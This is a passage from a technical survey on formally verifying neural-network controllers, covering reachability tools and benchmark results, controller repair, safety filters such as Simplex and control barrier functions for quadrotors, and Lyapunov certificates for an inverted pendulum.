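The lead car then brakes with a constant command of −2 m/s². For the next five seconds, the distance between the cars must stay at least 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds times the following car's speed. At 30 m/s the required distance is 52 metres, and the cars start 79 to 100 metres apart.

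The requirement is fairly easy to meet. Even from the closest starting position, a car that ignored the lead car's braking and held its speed would still be about 67 metres behind it after five seconds. The proof therefore mainly rules out a network that speeds up. From the closest start, a constant command of 1 m/s² would violate the requirement.

### Following a set of states

A closed-loop verifier works in rounds, one for each update of the command:

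1. It starts with the set of all permitted starting states.
2. It encloses the network's outputs for every state in the set, usually with bound propagation.
3. It encloses the plant's motion over the next 0.1 seconds for all these states and commands, including the motion between updates.
4. It checks whether the enclosure overlaps the unsafe set.
5. It takes the states at the end of the 0.1 seconds as the new starting set and returns to step 2.

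Covering five seconds takes 50 rounds. If no enclosure overlaps the unsafe set, the requirement holds. An overlap does not prove a violation, because the enclosures are over-approximations.

### How the error accumulates

In a simple example, a plant has one variable x, whose next value is 0.5x + u, and a controller outputs u = −0.4x. The closed loop multiplies x by 0.1 at every step. If x starts between −1 and 1, it lies between −0.00001 and 0.00001 after five steps.

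A verifier that bounds the two terms separately gets a much larger range. The term 0.5x lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and u lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so their sum lies between −0.9 and 0.9. Reaching the upper bound would require x = 1 in the first term and x = −1 in the second, which is impossible because both terms depend on the same x. The range shrinks by only 10% per step, so the bound is still 0.59 after five steps.

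The computed range can even grow while the plant settles. If the next value is 0.7x + u and u = −0.6x, each step again multiplies x by 0.1, but bounding the two terms separately multiplies the width of the range by 1.3. After 50 steps, the length of the cruise control benchmark, the computed range would be about 500,000 times as wide as the starting range.

Boxes cause a similar error when there are several variables. Suppose the plant rotates its states by 45 degrees per step. The smallest upright box around a rotated square is about 1.4 times as wide as the square. After two steps, the square is upright again at its original size, but the box is twice as wide. Control theorists call this the wrapping effect.

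### Zonotopes, star sets and Taylor models

Verifiers limit these errors by recording how each quantity depends on the starting state. A zonotope describes a set as a centre plus fixed vectors, each multiplied by a variable between −1 and 1. In the example, x = α and u = −0.4α, so the next state is exactly 0.1α.

A real network is nonlinear, so its output might only lie within 0.01 of −0.4x. The verifier then adds a new variable β, and the next state is 0.1α + 0.01β. The bound on x settles at about 0.011 instead of falling to zero. Polynomial zonotopes also allow products such as α² and αβ, so they can describe curved sets.

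A star set also uses shared variables but adds linear constraints on them, so a verifier can handle a ReLU exactly. If the ReLU's input is α, the verifier creates one star with α ≥ 0 and output α, and another with α ≤ 0 and output 0. Splitting k undecided ReLUs this way can produce 2^k stars, so verifiers often over-approximate instead.

*Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) defines a Taylor model as a polynomial and an interval that bounds its error. For x between −0.5 and 0.5, x − x³/6 approximates sin x with an error of at most 0.0003. To bound x − sin x, a verifier can cancel the two x terms and get a range of about −0.021 to 0.021. Subtracting separate intervals for x and sin x would give −0.98 to 0.98.

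In closed-loop verification, the polynomials are functions of the starting state, so they keep the dependence across many steps. The error intervals do not. When a verifier multiplies two Taylor models with polynomials p₁ and p₂ and error intervals I₁ and I₂, the new interval must contain

B(p₁)·I₂ + B(p₂)·I₁ + I₁·I₂,

where B(p) is the range of p. These intervals grow like the separate bounds in the earlier example. When they become too large, a technique called shrink wrapping replaces them with a slightly larger polynomial set, which again depends on shared variables.

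### The tools and their results

CORA uses polynomial zonotopes to enclose both the network and the plant. CROWN-Reach combines the linear bounds of α,β-CROWN for the network with Taylor models for the plant, and JuliaReach combines zonotopes with Taylor models. NNV uses star sets for the network and relies on CORA for nonlinear plants. NNV did not take part in 2026, so its results come from Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*. The benchmarks and the computer were the same in both years.

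The table gives the time for a proof unless it states otherwise. "Unknown" means that the tool found neither a proof nor a violation.

| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | NNV (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s | 26.8 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s | unknown |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 4.1 s | 0.6 s | 4.1 s | 99.5 s |
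| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | unknown | 67 s | 825 s | unknown |
| Airplane | 12 | violated, 6.8 s | violated, 6.1 s | violated, 1.9 s | violated, 36 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown | unknown |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | unknown | unknown |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s | 405 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown | no result | unknown | unknown |
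| Cart-pole | 4 | smaller starting set only, 227 s | unknown | no result | unknown |

No tool is best on every benchmark. JuliaReach was the fastest of the four on cruise control, but it could verify the quadrotor only with a starting set one hundredth of the full width in each of six variables. CROWN-Reach verified the full set by dividing it into 1,024 parts, which took almost an hour. These times don't include the work developers do in advance to choose settings for each benchmark.

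The training method has a large effect on verification time. The two navigation networks have the same size and task, but the developers trained one of them on sets of states instead of single states. CORA verified that network about 180 times faster than the other.

Two benchmarks remain unsolved in their full form. In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft's speed limit depends on its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear requirement, but CORA's computed sets also grew out of control over the 40 steps, which suggests that accumulated error contributed. The cart-pole controller updates every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so a verifier must analyze 500 steps. CORA succeeded only with the starting set reduced to 40 per cent of its width in each dimension.

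A fifth tool, immrax, verified the cruise control benchmark in 0.12 seconds, but it treats the network as updating its command continuously instead of every 0.1 seconds, which makes it a different system. With continuous updates, the single pendulum violates a requirement that the other tools prove for periodic updates. For a satellite-like attitude control benchmark, Sasaki and colleagues list the immrax result as a violation in their table but as a proof in the text.

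Neither year's results include Verisig or POLAR, two other well-known tools, so their speed cannot be compared with these times. POLAR uses Taylor models for both the network and the plant. The original Verisig rewrites a network with smooth activation functions as a hybrid system, so a standard hybrid-system verifier can analyze the network and plant together.

These networks all have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, which makes them far smaller than the largest networks that open-loop verifiers have handled.

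### Branch and bound over the whole loop

Most closed-loop tools tighten loose bounds by splitting the starting set. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) extends branch and bound to every step of the loop. Its tool, CLIPPER, makes one copy of the network and plant for each control step and links the copies into a single graph. It encloses each nonlinear term of the plant between two linear functions, much as α,β-CROWN encloses an undecided ReLU, so the same bound propagation can run through both network and plant.

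When the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER can split a neuron in any copy of the network or a state variable at any step. In the cruise control benchmark, it could treat speeds above and below 28 m/s at step 20 as separate cases. It uses gradients to estimate which split would tighten the bound most.

CLIPPER first runs a fast analysis that puts a box around the states after each step. It bounds the network and plant together within a step, so it would find the correct factor of 0.1 in the one-variable example, but it is still subject to the wrapping effect. If the check fails, CLIPPER runs a slower analysis that expresses later states as linear functions of the starting state, which preserves the dependence between steps.

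Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 instances from the 2025 competition. It certified six of the eight requirements that hold and computed reachable sets for the four that do not. CORA produced a result on eight of the 12 and immrax on seven. CLIPPER took 0.5 seconds on cruise control and CORA took 60.4, but CORA was faster on the unicycle and both navigation networks. No tool solved the quadrotor or docking instances.

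With the same number of splits, CLIPPER produced final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller when it split later states than when it split only the starting set, but the analysis took 15 to 25 per cent longer.

These results are for a simplified plant in which the researchers replaced continuous motion with discrete steps, calculating each new state as the old state plus its current rate of change times the step length. This can change whether a requirement holds. Three of the four requirements that failed in this test had proofs for the continuous plant in the 2026 competition. The change also affected the other tools. CROWN-Reach verified continuous cruise control in 2.9 seconds but could not verify the discrete version. The comparison therefore does not show how CLIPPER would rank on continuous motion, and CLIPPER's proofs do not automatically apply to a real car.

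### When the distance reading is wrong

The benchmark assumes the network receives the exact distance and speeds. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) verify controllers that receive inaccurate state estimates. They assume the estimate equals the true state x plus an error e within known limits, and treat the error as chosen by an adversary.

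Hamilton-Jacobi analysis works backwards from the unsafe states. Engineers choose a function l(x) that is positive in safe states and zero or negative in unsafe ones. For the cruise control benchmark, l could be the actual distance minus the required distance. The value V(x, t) is the lowest l that the adversary can force between time t and the end of the horizon, starting from state x. If V(x, t) is positive, the controller keeps the system safe until the horizon ends.

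At the final time, V equals l. The solver then moves backwards in time and calculates how fast the adversary can lower V:

H = min over d and e of ∇V · f(x, π(x + e), d).

Here, f gives the plant's motion, π is the controller, d is a disturbance such as wind, and ∇V points in the direction in which V rises fastest. The minimum occurs at the error and disturbance that push the plant most strongly towards danger.

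This minimum is hard to compute exactly for a neural network. Lin and colleagues therefore use an open-loop verifier to bound the network's outputs over all possible estimates, and let the adversary choose any command within those bounds. For example, if the distance reading may be off by 2 metres and the resulting commands lie between −1.5 and −0.9 m/s², the analysis considers every command in that range, including any that the network would never give. This keeps the guarantee valid but can make a safe controller look unsafe.

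Lin and colleagues demonstrate the method on an aircraft that taxies by camera and on a rover with a neural network controller. The method avoids the errors from repeatedly enclosing sets, but standard solvers store V on a grid, so the six-variable cruise control model would be as impractical for them as for a grid-based shield. The method also requires a known limit on the estimation error. They note that a wide enough limit covers every error, but choosing that limit for a camera network is difficult, and a very wide one may leave no state that the analysis can prove safe.

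### What five seconds leave unproved

A finite-horizon proof does not show that the plant will stay safe after the horizon ends. The car that ignores the lead car's braking meets the cruise control requirement for all five seconds. If the lead car kept braking, the gap would become too small less than two seconds later, and the cars would collide after about ten seconds.

Extending the horizon would require a more realistic model of the lead car as well as more computing time. The benchmark's lead car brakes with a constant command, so in the equations it would stop after about 16 seconds and then drive backwards. Each additional step would also add approximation error. A guarantee for all time needs a certificate, unless later steps stop adding new states.

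The proof also covers only one braking manoeuvre from a narrow range of speeds. Covering speeds from 20 to 40 m/s for both cars in steps of 0.2 m/s would require 10,000 such proofs. At three seconds each, they would take about eight hours and still cover only one braking strength.

### When verification fails

A proof may fail because the controller is dangerous or because the enclosure is too loose. CORA therefore simulates random runs first. If one violates the requirement, CORA recomputes that run with enclosures, because rounding errors make an ordinary simulation unreliable as proof. If none does, engineers can divide the starting set further or use a more precise representation. They can also retrain the network, but this may introduce new failures elsewhere.

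Kresse and colleagues instead repair only the parts of a controller that cause the failure. Their method, ReachECO, applies to controllers that divide the state space into cells and assign one action to each. Their controllers are logic circuits trained by gradient descent, so a repair can change individual cells exactly.

ReachECO follows the reachable sets forwards until one becomes unsafe, then searches for other actions that avoid the danger. If it finds none, the mistake happened earlier, so it goes back one step and searches for a safe sequence one step longer. Repairs for different failures may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver looks for one assignment that satisfies them all. The method either returns a certified controller or reports that it found no repair.

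ReachECO repaired all five controllers for a simpler cruise control task and proved them safe for all time. The task has only two variables, relative distance and relative speed. The lead car drives at constant speed, and only a collision counts as unsafe. The controllers' average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

The table compares repair methods on this task. "Lost states" are those from which a collision is unavoidable.

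| Method | Information supplied | Verified afterwards | Time | Behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | All lost states | Yes | 2 s | 8.2% |
| Retraining guided by the verifier BBReach | All lost states | Yes | 25 s | 96.9% |
| Retraining guided by the verifier NCubeV | All lost states | Yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% |
| ReachECO, with full braking as the only repair | Collisions only | Yes | 19 s | 12.6% |
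| Retraining with STLGym | Collisions only | No | 47 s | 41.4% |

The NCubeV and STLGym results are for ReLU networks instead of logic circuits, so part of the difference may come from the controllers. ReachECO also benefits from a task with an obvious emergency action, full braking. Searching 11 steps deep with 11 possible actions gives about 285 billion action sequences. When ReachECO was given only the collision states, the full search became infeasible for the larger starting set, but restricting repairs to full braking made it feasible.

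Having more information about the lost states also reduces the search. With a smaller starting set, repair took an average of 163 seconds when ReachECO did not record lost states, 29 seconds when it recorded them as it found them, and 3 seconds when it had them all in advance.

ReachECO also certified that three logic-circuit controllers for spacecraft docking remain safe until the spacecraft docks. It changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001 per cent of the total, in the controller with the most unsafe behaviour. The competition's docking network remains unverified, so choosing a controller that is easier to analyse may be more effective than improving the verifier.

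In a third task, a simulated car had no unsafe runs in 1,000 tests, but verification found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds and certified the result. The simulations almost never visited some of those cells, and Kresse and colleagues cannot tell whether the tests missed a rare danger or the enclosure was too loose. If the enclosure was too loose, the original controller was already safe, but the repair made a proof possible.

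## A quadrotor: safety filters from control theory

Safety filters are the control-theory counterpart of shields. While ReachECO changes a controller to make it safe, a safety filter leaves the controller unchanged and corrects its commands during operation. Most safety filters work directly with the plant's equations of motion and need no grid of cells. This suits a quadrotor, whose usual model has 12 state variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate.

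The designs share three parts: a performance controller such as a neural network, a set of safe states, and a backup action that keeps the plant in that set. An example shows how they differ. A quadrotor flies at 15 m/s towards an obstacle 20 metres away and can brake at up to 6 m/s². It needs 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 metres to stop, so it has 1.25 metres to spare when its network outputs a command to coast.

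### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is the oldest of these designs. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant for testing new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. A decision module lets the complex controller act as long as that is safe and otherwise switches to a simple backup controller.

The backup can guarantee safety only if it takes over in time. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a rover whose backup brakes as hard as possible. Its recoverable region is the set of states where the braking distance is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle. The decision module switches to the backup if the proposed action would take the rover out of this region within the next time step. If the quadrotor's controller updates every 0.1 seconds, coasting for one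 step would leave it 18.5 metres from the obstacle, less than the 18.75 metres it needs to stop, so the module switches to full braking.

The recoverable region is an invariant set, but it can be much smaller than the winning region. If the backup only brakes, for example, the recoverable region excludes states from which the quadrotor cannot stop in time but could still swerve around the obstacle.

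In the original architecture, the backup stays in control until someone re-enables the performance controller. Phan and colleagues return control automatically and retrain the network while the backup is in control. At their simulated rover's top speed of 0.8 m/s, the backup takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 metres, and it hands back control once the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The gap between the two distances prevents rapid switching.

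The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs. While it was in control, the network received about 71,000 training updates, with a large penalty for every action that would have left the recoverable region. The researchers then tested the network without a backup from 1,000 starting points:

| Result | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Proposed an unrecoverable action | 100 | 8 |
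| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

The obstacles were the same in training and testing, so these numbers do not show how well the network would do elsewhere.

A pendulum experiment in the same paper supports the penalty rule that Krasowski and colleagues recommend for shielded training. Networks that learned only from the backup's replacement actions proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while networks that received a penalty never did. This held for both an on-policy and an off-policy learning method.

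Simplex normally requires a proof that the backup is safe. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues replace that proof with checks at run time, so even the backup can be a neural network. In their case study, the architecture prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

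### Control barrier functions

Simplex switches abruptly from no correction to full braking. A control barrier function makes the correction grow as the danger approaches. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, set out the method. Engineers choose a function h of the state that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. In every state of the safe set, some available action must satisfy

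dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive rate constant. The condition lets h fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero. At the fastest permitted rate, h shrinks in proportion to e^(−γt), which never reaches zero. The safe set is therefore invariant.

At each update, the filter looks for the action u closest to the network's proposal u_net:

minimise ‖u − u_net‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh and the limits on u.

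For many vehicles dh/dt depends linearly on u. The problem is then a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

For the quadrotor, a suitable function is the distance left over after full braking, h = d − v²/12, which is 1.25 in the example. If the quadrotor brakes at b m/s², d falls at the rate v and v falls at the rate b, so

dh/dt = −v + (v/6)b = −15 + 2.5b.

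With γ = 1 per second, the filter requires −15 + 2.5b ≥ −1.25, which gives b ≥ 5.5. The permitted action closest to coasting (b = 0) is therefore braking at 5.5 m/s².

The rate constant determines how early the filter intervenes:

| γ (per second) | Distance at which coasting at 15 m/s is no longer allowed | Braking required at 20 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48.75 m | 5.75 m/s² |
| 1 | 33.75 m | 5.5 m/s² |
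| 4 | 22.5 m | 4 m/s² |
| 12 | 20 m | none |

This h is a valid barrier function because full braking makes dh/dt zero, so a permitted action exists whenever h is zero or positive. The plain distance, h = d, is not valid because its rate of change, −v, does not contain b, so the filter cannot influence it directly. With γ = 1, the condition would allow coasting at 15 m/s until the obstacle was 15 metres away, almost 4 metres too late.

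### From the rotors to the position

The example also assumes that the quadrotor can brake instantly. A real quadrotor first has to tilt by about 31 degrees to brake at 6 m/s² in level flight. If tilting takes 0.1 seconds, the quadrotor travels about 1.5 metres in that time, which is more than its margin.

The rotors produce a torque, which changes the quadrotor's rotation rate, which changes its tilt and therefore its acceleration. The torque therefore appears only in the fourth derivative of the position. Many filters avoid this complication by choosing an acceleration and leaving a separate controller to achieve it. Liu, İdikut and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions*, object that the proof then covers a simplified vehicle rather than the real quadrotor.

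Their own filter chooses the torques. For an obstacle with centre c and radius r, they start with h₀ = ‖p − c‖² − r², where p is the quadrotor's position, and define

hᵢ = dhᵢ₋₁/dt + kᵢhᵢ₋₁ for i = 1 to 4,

with positive constants kᵢ. The torques appear in h₄, and the filter requires h₄ ≥ 0. If h₀ to h₃ are all zero or positive at the start, this keeps h₃ from becoming negative, which in turn protects h₂, h₁ and finally h₀. Thrust already appears in the second derivative, so the filter chooses how fast the thrust's rate of change should vary and integrates twice to get the thrust.

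Liu and colleagues tested the filter on a real quadrotor with an onboard computer. The filter ran at 250 Hz and solved each problem within the available 4 milliseconds. The nominal controller tracked a straight line through nine cylindrical obstacles, and the filter steered the quadrotor around them. The quadrotor reached the goal without a collision in all three flights, and h₀ never became negative. They do not report how often the filter intervened.

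The smallest value of h₀ was 0.00311. Because h₀ is a difference of squares and the radius is at least 0.3 metres, the quadrotor was then no more than about 5 millimetres outside the modelled obstacle. The real clearance was greater, since the model enlarges every obstacle by a safety margin. Liu and colleagues instead give the distance as about 5.5 centimetres, which is roughly the square root of h₀.

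None of 300 simulated flights with 12, 20 or 28 obstacles ended in a collision, which is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 1 per cent. The quadrotor reached the goal in 261 flights. In the other 39, it stopped at the edge of an obstacle and stayed there. Such deadlocks violate only the liveness requirement of reaching the goal, which the barrier condition does not cover. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses these unwanted resting points and the endless loops that filters can also cause.

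### Flights with wind, payloads and modelling errors

In theory, h never becomes negative if the model is right. In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a quadrotor with a target speed of 1 m/s flew through a cluttered hallway to a dead end, where it hovered. The filter combined all the obstacles into one barrier function, whose value dipped slightly below zero several times, which the paper attributes to modelling errors and changing observations. The original obstacle constraints still held throughout the flight because the combined function was stricter.

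A larger error can cause a real violation. *LBA-CBF* (2026) describes tests on a Crazyflie 2.1, a quadrotor weighing about 28 grams, as it hovered beside an obstacle with a payload swinging below it. A standard barrier filter, whose model omitted the payload's pull, violated the safety constraint. An adaptive filter satisfied the constraint by estimating the current force, which it did by comparing recent motion with 250,000 candidate forces.

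Another option is to design for the worst expected wind from the start. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Filter for Multicopter Collision-Free Tracking under disturbances* (2024) reports that a learned controller with a robust barrier filter flew the same type of quadrotor without collisions while a fan blew at it.

### Predictive safety filters

Finding a valid barrier function is difficult for complicated plants. A predictive safety filter instead searches for a safe plan at every step. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, compute a sequence of N actions that meets four conditions:

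1. The plan starts at the current state and follows the model's equations of motion.
2. Every planned state and action stays within its limits.
3. The last state lies in a terminal safe set, where a known controller can keep the plant safe forever.
4. The first action is as close as possible to the network's proposal.

If a plan exists that starts with the proposed action, the filter accepts the action unchanged. Otherwise it uses the first action of the closest plan.

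For the quadrotor, the terminal set could be hovering in free space. With steps of 0.1 seconds, no safe plan starts with coasting, but the quadrotor can stay safe by braking at about 1 m/s² in the first step and at the full 6 m/s² afterwards. The plan must cover at least 2.5 seconds, the time the quadrotor needs to stop. With a horizon of 2 seconds, the quadrotor would still be moving at 3 m/s at the end of the plan, so the filter would find no solution even though the state is safe.

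Even if the filter finds a plan at one step, a full-length plan may not exist at the next. If the new search fails, the filter shortens the horizon by one step. The rest of the previous plan still leads to the terminal set, so it solves the shorter problem. After N failures in a row, the plant has reached the terminal set and the known controller takes over.

This argument requires an exact model. To allow for errors, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits for states further into the future. In their normalised form, the limits shrink by a fraction

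εᵢ = ε(1 − √ρ^i)/(1 − √ρ)

at step i, where ρ describes how quickly feedback can correct a deviation. Their simulated pendulum uses ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99, so the limits shrink by 2 per cent at the first step and by about 38 per cent at the twentieth. If the model error stays within a sufficiently small bound with probability p, the plant remains safe at all times with at least that probability.

The pendulum had to swing up from hanging to upright (180 degrees) without passing 185 degrees. The controller learned this in eight attempts without a violation, and the filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the learning controller broke the limits. But the researchers chose the tightening by running random simulations, so the example lacks a complete proof.

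Real vehicles usually need larger error bounds than simulated ones. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) reports a much larger model mismatch for a Crazyflie 2.0 flying figures of eight than for the paper's purely simulated tasks, which made the filter more conservative. Using the filter during training reduced constraint violations by a factor of more than 17 compared with unfiltered training. The training was done in simulation, so this factor does not describe violations in real flight.

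### Model predictive shielding

A predictive filter has to solve an optimisation problem over the whole plan. The method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) only has to simulate a plan. It applies the network's action in a simulator, then runs a backup controller for up to N steps. If the backup reaches a known invariant set without passing through an unsafe state, the real plant executes the network's action. Otherwise, it executes the backup's action.

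The proof is by induction. At the start, the backup can bring the plant to safety. The method uses the network's action only if this remains true afterwards. Otherwise it uses the backup's action, which always continues a manoeuvre that brings the plant to safety. Unlike Simplex, the method checks only the state that the plant is about to enter, so it never has to compute the whole recoverable region. The quadrotor would brake fully, as it does under Simplex.

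Bastani's backup first uses a recovery controller, which can itself be a neural network, to try to bring the plant to rest. A simple feedback controller with a verified invariant set then keeps it there. In a simulated task, a cart had to move to the right while balancing a pole. The network had trained on runs of 200 steps and was safe for that long even without a shield. In runs of 1,000 steps, almost none of the states the unshielded network visited were safe, while the shielded controller stayed safe throughout. The shield reduced the distance the cart travelled in the 200-step runs.

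The proof assumes that the motion is deterministic and known and that the robot observes every obstacle accurately. *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when new obstacles appear and the backup plan stops working. In two simulated quadrotor tasks, the quadrotor could only retrace its route when the method had a single plan. The table gives the share of 100 runs that ended in a collision or without a permitted action, and the average computing time per step.

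| Method | Backup plans | Warehouse, 45 moving obstacles | Open space, 48 moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predictive shielding | One | 77%, 0.2 ms | 100%, 0.2 ms |
| Backup CBF | One | 74%, 97 ms | 15%, 5.0 ms |
| Policy CBF | One | 75%, 11 ms | 1%, 0.6 ms |
| Multiple-backup CBF | Several | 85%, 141 ms | 84%, 12 ms |
| Policy Library CBF | Several | 0%, 23 ms | 0%, 2.5 ms |

All the methods except model predictive shielding turn simulated backup manoeuvres into a barrier condition. The new method, Policy Library CBF, simulates many manoeuvres in parallel, such as stopping or flying in a particular direction. It discards any that would cause a collision and, from the rest, uses the one whose barrier condition permits the largest set of actions.

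The choice among plans mattered as much as their number. The multiple-backup method also had many manoeuvres, but it always picked the one that changed the current command least, which can delay an evasive turn until it is too late. In open space, the difference between one failure and none in 100 runs is too small to show that the library helped.

These results do not contradict Bastani's theorem, because the obstacles violated its assumptions. In such conditions, Kim and colleagues' method guarantees only that a manoeuvre is safe for a few seconds given the obstacles known so far, not that a safe manoeuvre will exist later.

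They also ran the method on a small rover that drove between waypoints for three minutes while three people walked through its workspace. The filter compared 50 manoeuvres, each simulated 3 seconds ahead, and was set to send commands at 20 Hz. A second test used a real quadrotor with all computation on board, but its moving obstacles were virtual, so a mistake could not have caused a physical collision.

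### The largest safe set

All these filters may reject safe actions if the barrier function, terminal set or backup is poorly chosen. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest possible safe set. Lin and colleagues used it to verify a fixed controller. When used to build a filter, the analysis instead assumes that the controller takes the best action in every state against the worst disturbance, as *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) describes.

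With l(x) as the distance to the unsafe set, the value V(x) is the smallest distance that will ever occur. On a grid, the solver starts with V = l and repeatedly applies

V_new(x) = min{ l(x), max over u, min over d of V(x′) },

where u is the action, d is the disturbance and x′ is the state one short time step later. This is the backward search for the winning region with distances in place of the labels "lost" and "not lost". When the values stop changing, the states with V ≥ 0 form the largest safe set.

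For the quadrotor without wind, the value at 20 metres and 15 m/s falls as the analysis looks further ahead:

| Time considered | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 2.5 s or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance under full braking | 20 m | 8 m | 2 m | 1.25 m |

The final value equals the barrier function h = d − v²/12. In this simple case, the braking formula gives the solution that the grid method would compute numerically. A 12-variable quadrotor has no such formula, and its grid would be far too large, as explained for grid-based shields.

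A filter built on V can allow every action while V is positive and, at V = 0, only those that keep the plant in the safe set. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) derives this rule for continuous time. Under this rule, the quadrotor could coast for another 0.08 seconds before braking fully. A filter that updates only every 0.1 seconds would brake too late, so engineers have to trigger it while V is still positive. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) combines the two theories, so that a reachability value can also be used in a barrier condition to produce a gradual correction.

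### Assumptions compared with those of a shield

The assumptions behind a safety filter correspond closely to those of a shield from a safety game:

| Shield | Safety filter | Example of a failure for the quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| The game includes every move the environment can make | The disturbance stays within its bound | A tailwind that adds 0.5 m/s² raises the stopping distance to 20.5 m |
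| The stored states belong to a winning region | The barrier function is valid, or the terminal set is invariant | With h = d, the filter allows coasting for too long |
| The plant can carry out every listed action | The model contains the true input limits | If the real braking limit is 5 m/s², the quadrotor hits the obstacle at 5 m/s |
| The table lookup finishes in time | The optimisation or simulation finishes in time | A delay of 0.1 s leaves 18.5 m, and stopping takes 18.75 m |

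In each failure the guarantee of collision avoidance no longer applies, even if the software works exactly as designed.

After an unexpected disturbance, a filter may have no permitted action left. Suppose a gust leaves the quadrotor at h = −0.25, still flying at 15 m/s. The barrier condition then requires h to rise, which takes braking at 6.1 m/s², slightly more than the limit. Predictive filters can also run out of permitted actions. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second optimisation problem that permits violations but penalises them. The second problem always has a solution, which steers the plant back towards states where the original filter works. This does not guarantee that the plant avoids a collision before it reaches them.

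An invalid barrier function is harder to notice, because the filter can work normally in most states. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) tested two learned barrier functions on a simulated quadrotor. One met the barrier condition in at least 99.9 per cent of the tested states away from hover but in only 69.6 per cent at hover. With the better function, 5 of 576 runs still ended in a collision. The collisions stopped when the researchers added a separate check and an emergency brake.

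Input limits can also make valid barrier functions conflict. For example, an obstacle ahead may require braking of at least 5.5 m/s², while another aircraft close behind allows at most 4 m/s². The filter can satisfy either condition alone, but not both. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) finds that too little available acceleration can leave a quadrotor's filter without a solution, and that faster flight requires more frequent and stronger corrections. For linear systems, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests that prove in advance that a solution will exist throughout a region. Liu and colleagues have no such proof for the full quadrotor and infer from their simulations that solutions remain available.

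The methods differ most in what happens when the computer runs out of time. Model predictive shielding can treat an unfinished simulation as a failed one and use the backup, so its proof still holds. A predictive filter can continue with its previous plan if the model is accurate enough. A basic barrier filter stores no plan, so it needs a separate emergency action. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents a learned approximation that responds faster, but the formal guarantee applies only to the exact optimisation.

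## An inverted pendulum: certificates that hold for all time

An inverted pendulum is a rod that stands above its pivot and falls unless a controller keeps applying torque. Its state is the rod's angle and angular velocity. A proof that covers only five seconds is of limited use, because the controller has to work for as long as the machine is on.

A certificate can prove safety with no limit on the time horizon. It is a function that assigns a number to every state, chosen so that a condition on one step rules out failure at all later steps. The verifier has to check that condition for every state in a region, but it doesn't follow a set of states through the loop from step to step, so enclosure errors don't accumulate.

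### A plant with one neuron

Consider a plant with one state variable x, which moves 20 per cent further from zero at every step if nothing stops it. The controller is a single neuron with output −tanh(x), which always lies between −1 and 1. The next state is

x′ = 1.2x − tanh(x).

Let V(x) = x².

| x | Next x | V now | V at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.438 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 3.801 | 16 | 14.45 |
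| 4.9 | 4.880 | 24.01 | 23.82 |
| 5.1 | 5.120 | 26.01 | 26.22 |

V falls whenever tanh|x| is greater than 0.2|x|, which holds for nonzero x with |x| below about 4.9995. At |x| = 5 the plant drifts outwards by 1 per step, and the neuron can move it back by at most 1. A run that starts inside the 4.9995 limit therefore stays inside forever and approaches zero, while a run that starts outside it moves away.

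A function like V is a Lyapunov function. Its conditions, for a region that the closed loop never leaves, are:

1. V is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else in the region.
2. V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for every state in the region, where κ is a constant between 0 and 1.

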